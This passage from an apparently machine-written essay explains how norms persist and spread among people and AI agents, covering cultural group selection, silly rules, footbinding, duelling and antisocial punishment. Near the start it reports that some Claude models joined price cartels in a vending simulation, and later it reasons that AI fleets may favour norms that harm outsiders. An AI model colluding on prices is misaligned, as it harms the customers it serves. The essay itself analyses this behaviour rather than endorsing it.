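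These results describe the very long run, which may never arrive. With 200 possible partners instead of 20, leaving the stag equilibrium takes at least 51 mistakes in one round, which has about a one in three billion chance of happening. A large group that starts out hunting stag may therefore keep doing so for as long as anyone observes it. *Axelrod's metanorms models* shows that in Axelrod's simulation, any population in which everyone follows the same strategy stays that way forever if there are no random changes, but with random changes the long-run result doesn't depend on where the population started. Models in which people also learn imperfectly can move between conventions much faster, and don't always select the same one.

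The calculations also assume that people make mistakes independently. Twenty AI agents running on the same model don't, because one update from the developer can change how all of them behave at once. Such an update could end a bad convention that independent mistakes would almost never end, but it could just as easily end a good one.

### What stability is evidence of

If a norm has lasted for years inside a group, breaking it probably doesn't benefit any single member. Its survival is weak evidence that it benefits the group, and even weaker evidence that it benefits anyone outside. In Andon Labs' vending simulation, some of the Claude models joined price cartels. If a group of such agents punished any seller who undercut the agreed price, their cartel could be just as stable as an agreement never to lie to customers, because punishment can make breaking either agreement unprofitable. The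 harm to customers who pay the higher prices wouldn't make the cartel less stable, because they aren't the ones who punish sellers.

The models are also easier to apply to people in a game than to AI agents at work, because someone has to specify the payoffs. *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes an agent that buys supplies for a firm. The firm tells it to "get a good deal", and it also tries to be helpful to the supplier's agent, but nobody has assigned a value to either aim. What counts as a loss for this agent depends on its instructions and training. An observer can't infer from a stable norm among such agents what the norm is worth to them, let alone to the people they act for.

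### Silly rules

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* that rules can be indirectly useful even when following them brings no direct material benefit to anyone. They call these "silly rules". Their example comes from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. In one season the men carried 402 arrows on nine trips and used nine of them, and they shot most of their game with shotguns. The rules for making arrows matter a great deal to the Awá. Only dark feathers are acceptable, although an arrow with bright feathers would fly just as well. The others mock the one man who makes his arrows differently, and he doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

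Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules give people more chances to see whether anyone is enforcing the rules. They simulated groups of 100 agents, some of whom punished violations. When an important rule applied, the potential victim gained 1 point if the bystander was a punisher and lost 1 point if not, so staying in the group was worthwhile only if more than half of its members were punishers. The agents had to learn the share of punishers by watching. When a silly rule applied, the victim had nothing to gain or lose, but everyone involved still learned whether the bystander was a punisher.

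In one test, 60% of agents were punishers, but members had become less confident of this. When 90% of interactions involved silly rules and punishers lost very little by showing their willingness to punish, about 75% of groups survived, with an average of 50 members left. Groups with fewer silly rules collapsed more often or lost most of their members. When only 40% of agents were punishers and leaving was the right choice, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. But if members already knew how many punishers there were, silly rules were just a burden. And when punishers lost more by showing their willingness to punish, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly.

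In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on agents that learned everything by trial and error. Eight agents at a time moved around a grid eating berries of 24 colours, each worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous, but only after 100 steps did the poison take effect and reduce the value of every berry to 1 point. In some populations, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that broke the taboo appeared to the others in a different colour, and any agent that hit it with a "punishing beam" gained a net 15 points. Other populations had a second taboo, on a harmless berry.

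Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. Populations with both taboos avoided it better than those with only the useful one, and were less likely to go back to punishing the innocent. They had more practice at punishing, and agents benefit from learning to avoid violations only once others punish reliably. However, the populations with both taboos had a higher total score only in the middle stages of learning. Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) published a later version of the study as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*.

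The experiment can't explain where silly rules come from, because the researchers supplied the taboos. They also rewarded agents for punishing, which removed the second-order free-rider problem. Both studies suggest that a group can benefit from having some silly rules, but neither gives a reason to think any particular rule is good. A group could get the same practice from a rule about hats as from one that humiliates some members.

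*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can learn arbitrary norms from the agents around them. A newcomer joined agents who were discussing difficult exam questions. The others shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed a hidden norm, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". If the newcomer broke the norm, it was told only "No response." Across 48 such norms, agents with only a memory of earlier discussions mostly failed to learn, even when they ran on a frontier model. Adding a component designed to work out the norm helped a lot, but the results varied with the model and the type of norm.

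Wynn and colleagues then gave the established agents some meaningless habits as well as the norm they enforced. The newcomers copied both, and the better they followed the norm, the more of the habits they copied. They kept copying the habits even when the researchers penalised them for it. In Henrich and Boyd's model, conformity matters because it keeps punishers punishing, but agents that copy this indiscriminately could keep a useless habit going without any punishers.

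## How competition between groups selects norms

Suppose there are two neighbouring villages of 20 people. In one, everybody spends 5 points of effort a day copying out messages by hand, and the village loses 100 points a day. In the other, everybody spends the same effort keeping rubbish out of the well. Clean water is worth 15 points a day to each villager, so the village gains 200 points a day overall. Both rules are stable, because a villager who breaks either one loses more in fines than they save in effort. Over the years, the village with the clean well will probably raise more children, and people from the other village may start to copy it or move there.

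Cultural group selection is the spread of norms because the groups that hold them outlast other groups, attract members from them or inspire them to imitate. Darwin made a similar argument in *The Descent of Man*, that a tribe whose members were always ready to help each other and make sacrifices for the common good would defeat most other tribes. Henrich and Boyd's model would let people enforce almost anything, so they relied on competition between groups to explain why people so often enforce cooperation. *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation* (Richerson, Baldini and colleagues, 2016) brings together the evidence that cultural group selection has happened in human history.

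### Survival, imitation and migration

A norm can spread because it helps a group survive. Groups with the norm may grow faster, split into daughter groups, avoid feuds or win wars, and eventually replace groups without it. This tends to be slow, because groups don't often fail. Imitation can be quicker. If people copy whoever is doing well and can see how their neighbours live, a poor village may adopt a rich village's rules, especially once a few influential people have done so. People can also leave a badly run group for a better one, which weakens the group they leave and may push its leaders to adopt other groups' norms.

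Richerson and colleagues think all three processes were at work when empires expanded. War can spread the winners' culture without killing the losers. The Comanche, for example, took captives as slaves, and within a generation or two the captives and their children had become Comanche.

The three processes needn't favour the same norms. A village that forces every young man to fight may win its wars but lose people to gentler places. Imitators can copy only what they notice, so they might take up a rich neighbour's festivals and miss the irrigation rules that made it rich. Similarly, an AI company can go bankrupt, its rivals can copy it, and its customers can leave. An assistant that customers love could still bankrupt its developer if it is too expensive to run.

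### What keeps groups different

Competition between groups can change which norms are common only if the groups differ, and migration tends to make them alike. Suppose 90% of one group carries a certain gene and 10% of an equally large neighbouring group does. If a tenth of each group moves to the other every generation and has children there, the gap shrinks from 80 percentage points to about 9 in ten generations. *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Richerson, Boyd and Henrich, 2002) gives this as the reason most biologists doubt that group selection on genes matters much, except among close kin. If the gene makes its carriers sacrifice themselves for others, selection within each group also works against it, which shrinks the gap even faster.

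Norms can survive migration because newcomers can change their norms but not their genes. If everyone who arrives adopts the local norm, the gap stays at 80 points. Newcomers may adopt it because they copy the majority, fear punishment, or do better by fitting in, as when everyone else drives on the left. Dialect and dress help them tell whose behaviour to copy.

Institutions are also hard to copy. Outsiders rarely see how all the rules work together, and a new rule may be useless until many people follow it. When Genoese merchants became too rich and busy to keep track of each other's reputations, they adopted a legal system modelled on Roman law, which they already knew through the Church.

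But imitation, migration and the failure of groups that were different can also make groups more alike. Cultural group selection therefore depends on whether new differences arise as fast as old ones disappear. Researchers have to measure this because they can't work it out from theory.

### When a costly norm can spread

The hardest case is a norm that nobody enforces and that leaves its followers worse off than their neighbours. Suppose each follower gives up *c* points, and every group member, follower or not, gains *b* times the share of the group that follows the norm. In the coin game without fines, *c* is 10 and *b* is 20, since each player gets 20 coins back if everyone contributes.

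Let *x* be 1 for a follower and 0 for anyone else, and let *X* be the share of followers in that person's group. Then

payoff = baseline − *c* × *x* + *b* × *X*

If people pass on the norm faithfully, the mutation term in the Price equation is zero, and the norm spreads whenever payoff and *x* have a positive covariance. That covariance is

Cov(payoff, *x*) = *b* × Cov(*X*, *x*) − *c* × Var(*x*)

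Var(*x*) is the total variation in the norm. Since *X* is the same for everyone in a group, the differences between members of the same group cancel out of Cov(*X*, *x*), leaving the variation between groups, Var(*X*). The ratio Var(*X*)/Var(*x*) is F_ST, the share of all variation that lies between groups. Dividing everything by Var(*x*) shows that the norm spreads when

*b* × F_ST > *c*

Now take two groups of 100 people, with 90 followers in one and 10 in the other. Half of all the people are followers, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's share of followers is 0.4 away from the average, so the variance between groups is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. F_ST is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64, so *b* must be more than about 1.56 times *c*.

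More intuitively, the average follower lives in a group that is 82% followers and the average non-follower lives in one that is 18% followers, which gives the same number, 0.64, as the difference. Followers therefore receive 0.64 × *b* more from others than non-followers do, and the norm spreads if this exceeds what they give up. Biologists use the term assortment for the tendency of individuals with the same trait to interact with each other more often than they would by chance.

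The table shows what happens when the baseline is 10, *c* is 1 and *b* is 2, and people leave successors in proportion to their payoffs.

| Group | Followers' payoff | Non-followers' payoff | Share of followers now | Share in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly followers | 10.8 | 11.8 | 90% | 89.2% |
| Mostly non-followers | 9.2 | 10.2 | 10% | 9.1% |
| Both together | 10.64 | 10.36 | 50% | 50.7% |

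Followers do worse than non-followers in both groups, so their share of each group falls. Their share of the whole population still rises, because the group with more followers grows faster. If *b* were only 1.5, the average follower would end up 0.04 points behind the average non-follower and the norm would decline.

Even with a *b* of 2, the norm can't keep spreading forever. The share of followers keeps falling inside each group, and if nothing restores the difference between the groups, the norm will eventually die out in both. The condition predicts only the next step, so a norm that puts its followers at a disadvantage within their group lasts only if something keeps F_ST high, such as conformity or new groups of like-minded people.

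### How much real groups differ

In 2009 Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath compared cultural and genetic differences between neighbouring populations, using the World Values Survey for culture. The science writer Razib Khan explains their results in *Unitary mindfulness in collective action*. At the median F_ST for culture (about 0.066), the group's net gain from a norm must be at least 14.15 times its cost to an individual. For genes (F_ST about 0.003), it must be at least 311.5 times the cost. The net gain is *b* − *c*, so *b* must be about 15 times *c* for culture and about 312 times *c* for genes.

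When groups in the coin game differ as much as typical neighbouring countries, competition between them can spread voluntary contributing only if the organiser multiplies the pot by more than 15 instead of doubling it. If the tendency to contribute were genetic, the multiplier would have to exceed 312.

Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, measured the same thing among herders in northern Kenya. They asked 759 people from four ethnic groups, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, whether they agreed with 49 norms about matters such as raiding, crime and family life.

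| Groups compared | F_ST | How many times *c* the benefit *b* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| The two groups in the example | 0.64 | 1.56 |
| Norms of the Kenyan ethnic groups | 0.087 to 0.215 | 11.5 to 4.7 |
| Norms of neighbouring countries (median) | 0.066 | 15 |
| Norms of clans and territorial sections within a Kenyan ethnic group | 0.002 to 0.058 | 500 to 17 |
| Genes of neighbouring populations (median) | 0.003 | 312 |

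Culture clearly gives group selection more variation between groups to act on than genes do. But a threshold of 5 or 15 is still high for everyday favours, where the benefit may be only two or three times the effort. Defence and irrigation can meet the threshold more easily, because everyone gains a lot if everyone takes part.

Modern countries may also be a poor guide to the groups in which people evolved. The economist Samuel Bowles used a genetic F_ST of 0.076 for ancestral groups, which would lower the threshold for genes to about 13. Handley and Mathew note that critics consider this estimate inflated, and that among 27 neighbouring ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo the largest genetic F_ST was only 0.002.

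### Norms that are already stable

These thresholds don't apply to a norm that a group successfully enforces. If the other 19 people in the village with the clean well each fine a violator 1 point, the violator loses 19 points to save 5. Inside that village, *c* has in effect fallen from 5 to −14, so the rule can last even though following it takes effort, and a small benefit to the group may be enough to help it spread. Groups also don't need to differ enormously, because competition between them only has to select among norms that people already have reason to follow.

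This makes selection among stable norms much more plausible than selection for unrewarded sacrifice. It is still hard for a stable norm to get started in a new group. Handley and Mathew imagine one population that forbids stealing livestock from anyone who shares the rule, and another that forbids stealing only from relatives. The first population does better, but a member of the second who adopted the first's rule alone would break the local norm and suffer for it. To benefit from the rule, they would have to move to the first population, or most of their neighbours would have to switch at the same time.

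F_ST also has a different meaning when payoffs depend on what others do. Beheim and Bell (2024) analyzed a range of such games in *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes*. In the stag hunt, a higher F_ST helps stag hunting spread, because stag hunters mostly meet other stag hunters. When people only need to agree on something arbitrary, such as which side of the road to drive on, a higher F_ST slows the spread of the more common convention, because some groups keep the other one.

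A high F_ST can also do harm where people gain by being different. A whaling crew needs a harpooner, a helmsman and somebody to bail water, so a crew made up only of harpooners would catch little. If like-minded people keep to themselves, they may never find the partners they need. Large cultural differences between groups therefore don't show that competition is producing useful norms. One would also need to know whether people face something like the coin game or something more like a whale hunt.

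### Evidence from villages, herders and firms

The best-known estimate of how fast this process works comes from New Guinea. Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1995) used records of local societies to estimate how often groups died out or were absorbed by the victors after losing a conflict. According to Richerson and colleagues, a useful norm could spread to most groups in 500 to 1,000 years at these rates.

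By a rough calculation, for a norm to spread from 10% of groups to 90% in 500 to 1,000 years, between a tenth and a fifth of the groups without it would have to fail in each 25-year generation. This assumes that groups with the norm never fail, and that offshoots of the surviving groups of both kinds take over the land of those that do. Even with that much violence, the norm spreads slowly. This process could explain the gradual growth of societies over the past 10,000 years, but not a change in manners within a lifetime.

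Bad norms can also persist for a long time despite competition between groups. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran a public goods game in 16 societies and let the players punish each other. In some societies, players punished people who contributed a lot as well as people who contributed little, and cooperation stayed low. They still did this after their societies had competed with neighbours for centuries.

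The Nuer of what is now South Sudan are a standard example of a successful group. In the nineteenth century they expanded at the expense of the neighbouring Dinka and absorbed many of the people they defeated. Such cases are useful because neighbours with the same environment and technology can have very different institutions, which might explain why one of them wins. But we can't tell from one war of expansion which institution mattered, or whether the Nuer were just lucky. In a Tanzanian village shared by two ethnic groups, the Sukuma, who are expanding, divided money much more generously in an experimental game than the Pimbwe did. The Sukuma also have an elaborate system of village government that the Pimbwe lack. This fits the theory, but with only two groups, many other things could explain the difference.

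Handley and Mathew tried to test a more specific prediction. If competition between culturally different groups produced norms of cooperation, people should think they owe more to strangers from culturally similar groups. They gave the Kenyan herders 16 short stories about someone deciding whether to help a stranger or whether to harm one. Depending on the participant, the stranger came from the main character's own clan, a different clan or a different ethnic group. The participants then said whether the character had acted rightly.

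People approved of cooperation less often when the cultural distance was greater. An increase in F_ST from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted chance that a participant would approve. Differences in raiding norms predicted approval best, which makes sense if war is the main way these groups compete. People widely approved of sharing relief food with a hungry woman, even one from another ethnic group, but few approved of trusting a stranger to sell a cow and bring back the money.

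The result is weaker than it first appears. Apart from a special comparison between the Rendille and the Samburu, the analysis assigned the same F_ST value, an average over all pairs of groups, to everyone who heard about a stranger from another ethnic group. The study therefore mostly shows that these herders feel they owe more to their own ethnic group than to others, which other theories could also predict. F_ST and geographic distance were also closely correlated (0.93), so their effects are hard to separate, although distance had no significant effect of its own.

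In one comparison, contrary to the prediction, the Rendille approved of cooperating with the Samburu more than with another Rendille clan, although that clan was culturally closer to them. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and they need the larger Samburu as friends. Handley and Mathew suggest that Rendille elders may have worked out these norms by deliberation.

They do make a good case against some of the alternatives. If people made whatever rules were useful to them, we would expect rules against raiding other ethnic groups, since raiding causes half of all deaths among adult men in one part of Turkana territory. Elders do try to negotiate peace, but the usual norm forbids raiding other Turkana, who number nearly a million, and encourages raiding outsiders. Competition between ethnic groups can explain this, because the raiders' own group keeps the cattle and the grazing land.

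Patrick Francois and colleagues (2018) found that when competition between firms increased, so did cooperation within them. Handley and Mathew consider this the most direct support for the theory so far. Firms are also a closer comparison for AI developers than cattle herders are. However, the study didn't measure how much the firms differed culturally, so the increase may not have come from selection among their norms. Workers may cooperate more because they fear losing their jobs, and managers may respond to a new competitor by rewarding teamwork. To separate these explanations, we would need to know whether cooperative firms outlasted or outgrew uncooperative ones, or whether each firm changed its own behaviour.

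### The dispute over group selection

The psychologist Steven Pinker attacked the whole approach in a 2012 essay, "The False Allure of Group Selection". He denies that culture evolves in a Darwinian way, least of all at the level of groups. He argues that a society doesn't leave copies of itself as a bacterium does, and that people often invent their institutions on purpose. *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection* (2017), which defends the idea that selection acts on groups as well as individuals, counts Pinker as one of "a few doubters" left among qualified scientists.

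Lewontin's conditions require successors to resemble their predecessors, and cultures often do. Richerson and colleagues cite research on societies speaking Tupi languages in South America, in which cultural traits usually changed fewer than five times in 10,000 years. In Austronesian societies, political organisation mostly gained or lost complexity one step at a time. If people routinely redesigned their societies from scratch, such patterns would be hard to find. Deliberate invention is also compatible with the theory, because selection can act on variation from any source. Still, the better people are at foreseeing which institutions will work, the less competition between groups explains.

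Stuart West and other evolutionary biologists object that much of this is a confusion over words. Under Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping relatives spreads when the benefit times the relatedness exceeds the cost. The condition *b* × F_ST > *c* is the same rule with F_ST in place of relatedness, so talk of group selection seems to add nothing. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but this can't show that group selection doesn't happen, because evidence for one description is also evidence for the other. Describing the process in terms of groups is also convenient here, because unrelated people can share norms they learned from the same neighbours.

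West and colleagues also treat culture as a mechanism through which genes have their effects, which would leave it no evolutionary role of its own. But culture seems to have such a role. Genes that let adults digest milk became common where people kept dairy herds, so a cultural practice changed the course of genetic evolution.

Another objection is that cooperation doesn't need group selection if institutions can reward helpful people and punish the rest. The anthropologist Nicolas Baumard raised it in a comment on Cognition and Culture's *The cultural group selection hypothesis* (2009), pointing out that Elinor Ostrom had just won a Nobel Prize for showing that institutions can produce large-scale cooperation among selfish people. This explains how cooperation lasts inside a group, but not why one institution became more common than another that was just as stable. Competition between groups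 can explain that. Baumard's point still limits how much can be attributed to such competition. For example, villagers who can see that dirty water makes them ill may quickly agree on a rule for using the well, without any village having to fail first.

Richerson and colleagues admit that they can't quantify how much of human cooperation comes from cultural group selection. There is good evidence that human groups differ enough for this selection to work, and reasonable evidence that it has sometimes spread norms. The evidence that it was the main reason people cooperate is much weaker.

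### When the members of a group are copies

All of this evidence comes from people, so we can only infer how it applies to AI. Suppose two companies each run a fleet of 1,000 agents, all copies of the company's own model. In one fleet, 99% follow some norm, and in the other, 1% do. F_ST is then 0.96, and a costly norm can spread as long as *b* is more than 1.04 times *c*. In the coin game, *b* is twice *c*, so contributing would easily meet this condition even without fines. If the agents in each fleet were exactly alike, F_ST would be 1, and a norm would spread whenever its benefit to the fleet exceeded its cost.

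Free riding would also be rare inside such a fleet, because identical agents facing the same choice will mostly choose the same way. If one contributes, the others probably will too, whereas a human group usually contains a few people who would leave the work to others.

But F_ST would be much lower if both companies used the same model with similar instructions. Even identical agents can have different goals. Two copies of a model that negotiate for a buyer and a seller will aim for different prices, however similar their values are.

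Competition between fleets could also be much faster than competition between villages. The New Guinea estimate of 500 to 1,000 years amounts to 20 to 40 human generations. If companies replaced their fleets every six months and selection were equally strong, the same number of generations would take 10 to 20 years. But with only a handful of companies, luck would strongly influence the result.

None of this would make the fleets friendlier to each other, because the condition *b* × F_ST > *c* has no term for what happens to outsiders. If a norm costs each agent 1 point and brings every agent in its own fleet 2, the fleet gains a lead of 1 point per agent over a rival without the norm. If the norm also takes 4 points from every agent in the rival fleet, the lead grows to 5. When the fleets compete for the same customers or computing power, the harmful version will spread faster, even though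 it leaves the two fleets together worse off. The Turkana show that a group can be peaceful internally while fighting its neighbours. Richerson and colleagues report that violence among the Turkana causes about 1% of deaths among Turkana men, while raids between ethnic groups cause about half.

Beheim and Bell point out that selection might favour generosity towards outsiders where groups mainly trade, or help each other through bad years. That could be true of two AI fleets that each do something the other needs. It is less likely for fleets that sell the same service to the same customers, because they are rivals, like herders who want the same well.

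## Harmful norms that lasted

Norms that harm people can last for centuries, even in groups that compete with others. Whether competition would eventually remove such a norm depends on who it harms and what sustains it.

| Who loses | What keeps the norm going | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone who follows it | Each person expects the others to follow it | Footbinding, duelling |
| Most people, who privately reject it | People enforce it to hide their doubts | Witch hunts |
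| One part of the group | The other part gains, and losers who refuse alone do even worse | Unequal shares of work or pay |
| Outsiders | The group gains | Cattle raiding |

### Footbinding

Footbinding seems to have begun among palace dancers in China in the tenth or eleventh century. When a girl was about six, her mother bent the four smaller toes under the foot and kept it tightly bandaged day and night to mould it into a point four inches long. The first six to ten years were extremely painful, and perhaps one girl in ten died. By 1835, between half and four fifths of Chinese women had bound feet, depending on the region.

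The political scientist Gerry Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, explains footbinding by the marriage market. Families wanted their sons to marry women with bound feet, which they took as a sign of chastity and good breeding. A family that didn't bind its daughter's feet could expect her to stay single, so even parents who opposed the practice followed it. Mackie compares them to a theatre audience in which everyone is standing. They would all see just as well if everyone sat down, but a person who sits down alone can't see the stage.

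In Mackie's account, the custom at first served an emperor who had thousands of wives and concubines and wanted to be sure that their children were his. Women who could barely walk were easier to guard. Families just below the court copied the custom so that their daughters could marry into the court, and the families below them copied it in turn. The evidence for this origin is thin, but the custom would trap families in the same way however it began.

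Footbinding survived China's defeat in war. The Manchus, who did not bind their daughters' feet, conquered the country in the seventeenth century and banned the practice in 1665, with severe penalties. The ban failed, and so did another in 1847. Chinese families went on marrying each other, so their rulers' habits made no difference to a daughter's marriage prospects.

When footbinding ended, it ended quickly. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, footbinding fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. Mackie credits societies whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. One of these societies eventually had 300,000 members.

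Mackie also describes contrary evidence from the anthropologist Hill Gates, whose respondents almost never remembered hearing any propaganda against footbinding. Gates found that the practice had been more common where girls could work with bound feet, for example by making cloth at home, and argued that it declined because factories made cloth more cheaply. Both explanations could be partly right. Gates's fits the regional differences. Mackie's fits the speed of the change, since the decline would probably have been more gradual if each family had decided separately, as its own loom fell idle.

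### Genital cutting

Mackie argued that the same trap sustains female genital cutting in parts of Africa. In the most severe form, infibulation, the cutter removes a girl's external genitals and closes the wound, leaving a small opening. Infibulation can cause infection, infertility and death in childbirth. In a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students, about 60% wanted to abolish genital cutting, but 66% of the women and 50% of the men planned it for their own daughters.

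Imitation can spread good norms from one group to another, but it has also spread infibulation. The Sab of southern Somalia took up the practice during the twentieth century, reportedly to raise their status by copying the noble clans of the north. In parts of Sudan, poorer families adopted it to improve their daughters' chances of marrying high-status newcomers.

Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015), in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, disputed Mackie's explanation. They began by putting it into a simple model. A family gains *b* if its children marry successfully and loses *c* if it cuts its daughters. Marriages succeed only between families with the same practice. If a share *x* of families cut, then

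payoff from cutting = *b* × *x* − *c*

payoff from not cutting = *b* × (1 − *x*)

Families do better by cutting only when *x* is above (*b* + *c*)/2*b*. If *b* is 10 and *c* is 2, the threshold is 60%. Every family ends up cutting if *x* is above the threshold, and every family stops if it is below. Each community should therefore have a cutting rate close to 100% or close to zero.

Efferson and colleagues then measured the rates in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Parents might not answer honestly, so the researchers photographed the feet of about 2,300 girls who were starting school. In Gezira, families put henna on a young girl's feet only when they have her cut, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. Doctors also asked the girls about it during a routine examination. One community had a rate of 100%. The other 44 fell between the extremes, with no gap separating communities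 that cut from those that didn't.

This rules out the simple version of the trap in Gezira, where families who cut their daughters often live next door to families who don't. Expectations may still matter to some of them. In every community, some families said they would refuse a marriage because of the other family's practice, and others said they wouldn't. *Beyond the Tipping Point*, a Colby College study of data on five generations of women, suggests that each household has its own threshold. One might stop once 50% of the community has stopped, while another waits for 70%. A community can then get stuck with some families cutting and others not. If 30% of families would stop whatever the others did, and the rest would stop only once half had, the rate of cutting would stay at 70%.

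Kudo compared Burkina Faso, where the government has acted against genital cutting, with Mali. People of all ages in Burkina Faso now dislike the practice much more than Malians do, and Kudo suspects that this change in preferences explains the decline there. If so, many families weren't just waiting for their neighbours to stop. Mackie later learned that villages in Senegal had invented their own pledges and found that they worked, but the University of Zurich warns that such declarations may only bring together families already inclined to stop.

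### Duelling

Refusing a duel could ruin a gentleman. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) says that under many codes of honour, a man who fails to avenge an insult counts as a coward, which can bring further attacks on his family and disgrace his friends.

Alexander Hamilton had already lost a son to a duel when Aaron Burr challenged him in 1804. Hamilton wrote beforehand that duelling went against his religious and moral principles, but that he probably couldn't be useful in public life if he defied public opinion about it. Burr shot him, and he died the next day.

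Competition between countries put little pressure on duelling. Duels killed too few people to weaken an army, and a country's rivals often had duellists of their own. In Britain, duelling faded in the 1840s. After an officer killed his brother-in-law, a fellow officer, in a duel in 1843, the army changed its rules to say that honourable men could apologise and accept apologies. The change made it easier for all officers to refuse duels at the same time. German officers were still expected to fight under their code, and they continued to duel until the First World War.

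### Rules that people enforce but don't want

People sometimes enforce rules they dislike. In a witch hunt, accusing a neighbour may be the safest way to avoid being accused, so the hunt can continue even if hardly anyone believes in witches. Centola and colleagues suggest that people enforce such rules to convince others they are sincere, since someone who only obeys might be pretending. They call this the emperor's dilemma, after Hans Christian Andersen's story about an emperor whose subjects all admire clothes that don't exist.

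Their simulation contains 1,000 agents. A few are true believers, who always obey the norm and pressure their neighbours when too many of them disobey. All the others privately oppose it, with a strength of conviction *S* between 0 and 0.38. Let *P* be the share of an agent's neighbours who enforce the norm, minus the share who enforce the opposite. An opponent of the norm

- obeys if *P* > *S*
- also pressures others to obey if *P* > *S* + 0.125.

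The 0.125 represents the extra trouble of enforcing the norm. Suppose an opponent has eight neighbours and an *S* of 0.2. If two neighbours enforce the norm, *P* is 0.25 and the opponent obeys. If a third joins them, *P* is 0.375 and the opponent starts enforcing it too.

When all the agents could observe each other, five believers had no effect on the other 995. They also failed when the agents saw only their neighbours and the believers were far apart. But when the believers lived next to each other, the norm could spread to almost the whole population. If an opponent borders on three adjacent believers, there is about a two-thirds chance that they will turn the opponent into an enforcer. The new enforcers put pressure on their own neighbours, and before long the believers can stop enforcing the norm because their opponents are enforcing it. Adding an equal number of opponents who could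 never be swayed didn't prevent this.

Links between distant agents did stop the norm from spreading. When the researchers replaced more than about 1% of the local links with random ones, the norm spread less, and above 10% it didn't spread at all. Neighbours then had fewer neighbours in common, so a cluster of enforcers could no longer put enough pressure on the agents next to it. But outside contact might not help a group that already has such a norm, because once everyone enforces it, no one gains by stopping alone, even if they can all observe each other.

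In one version, agents who had enforced the norm for a long time started to believe in it, and the norm collapsed as a result. The converts no longer had doubts to hide, so they stopped pressuring others, and eventually two thirds of the population refused to obey. This result depends on converts caring too little about the norm to enforce it for its own sake, which is not true of every convert.

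*The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) looked for the same behaviour in 52 students. Each student tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine. Cups A and B came from the same bottle, and cup C also contained vinegar. The student saw the ratings of four other tasters, all simulated, who liked A and thought B was terrible. After the student had answered, another simulated taster gave A and B the same rating. Of the 51 students whose data survived a computer crash, 27 rated B below A.

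The students then graded each other's skill as tasters. Among those who had gone along with the majority, students who graded in public gave the dissenter lower marks than they gave the other tasters, while those who graded in private gave the dissenter higher marks. Some students therefore seem to have publicly criticised someone for an opinion they secretly shared.

The evidence is limited, because the result depends on 27 people in two conditions, and the worst they could do to the dissenter was give a bad grade. Eleven students rated B above A even though the wines were identical, so some of the 27 may honestly have preferred A. A second experiment, in which people judged an academic text, also found false enforcement. In a third, people believed that those who enforced a norm were sincere.

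Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell who supports a norm and who only pretends to. The economist Timur Kuran, whom Centola and colleagues cite, argued that much of the apparent support for Soviet communism came from people who feared that their neighbours would denounce them. A system like this can look stable and then collapse suddenly, because each person who speaks out makes it safer for the next. Most communist governments in Eastern Europe fell within a few months in 1989, after competing with richer Western countries for four decades.

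### Punishment that leaves groups worse off

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) describes the public goods experiment in 16 societies mentioned earlier. It involved 1,120 students in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens a round. For every token a player contributed, each member of the group got 0.4 tokens, or 1.6 in total. The groups played ten rounds without punishment and ten in which players could anonymously give up 1 token to take 3 from someone else.

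| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The results differed so much because people punished different players. In Boston, people punished almost only those who had contributed less than they had. In Muscat and Athens, they often punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. People contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (the rank correlation was −0.90). Contributions were between 1.3 and 2.2 tokens lower for each extra point of antisocial punishment in a group, but only about 0.5 tokens higher for each extra point of punishment against free riders.

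Some of the punishment of cooperators was revenge, since players who had just lost tokens to punishers spent more on it in the next round. This antisocial punishment was also heavier in countries where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. The correlations can't show whether weak institutions cause antisocial punishment, and a few dozen students are a poor sample of a country.

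Competition between groups should work against antisocial punishment. Players in Boston earned about 30.8 tokens a round before losses from punishment, while players in Athens earned about 23.4 on the same measure. But the players in Athens could not leave their groups or copy a more successful one.

In that game, contributing at least helped the group. Abbink and colleagues (2017), in *Peer Punishment Promotes Enforcement of Bad Social Norms*, changed the rules so that contributing made both the contributor and the group poorer, as if the organiser of the coin game shrank the pot instead of doubling it. When players could punish each other, they contributed more and the group lost more. In a second experiment, most people considered it socially inappropriate not to contribute, whether or not punishment was available. The players seem to have brought a normally useful rule into the laboratory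 and enforced it where it did harm.

### Unfair shares without prejudice

Some norms last because they benefit one part of the group. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor showed in *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019) and earlier papers that such norms can arise even if nobody is prejudiced.

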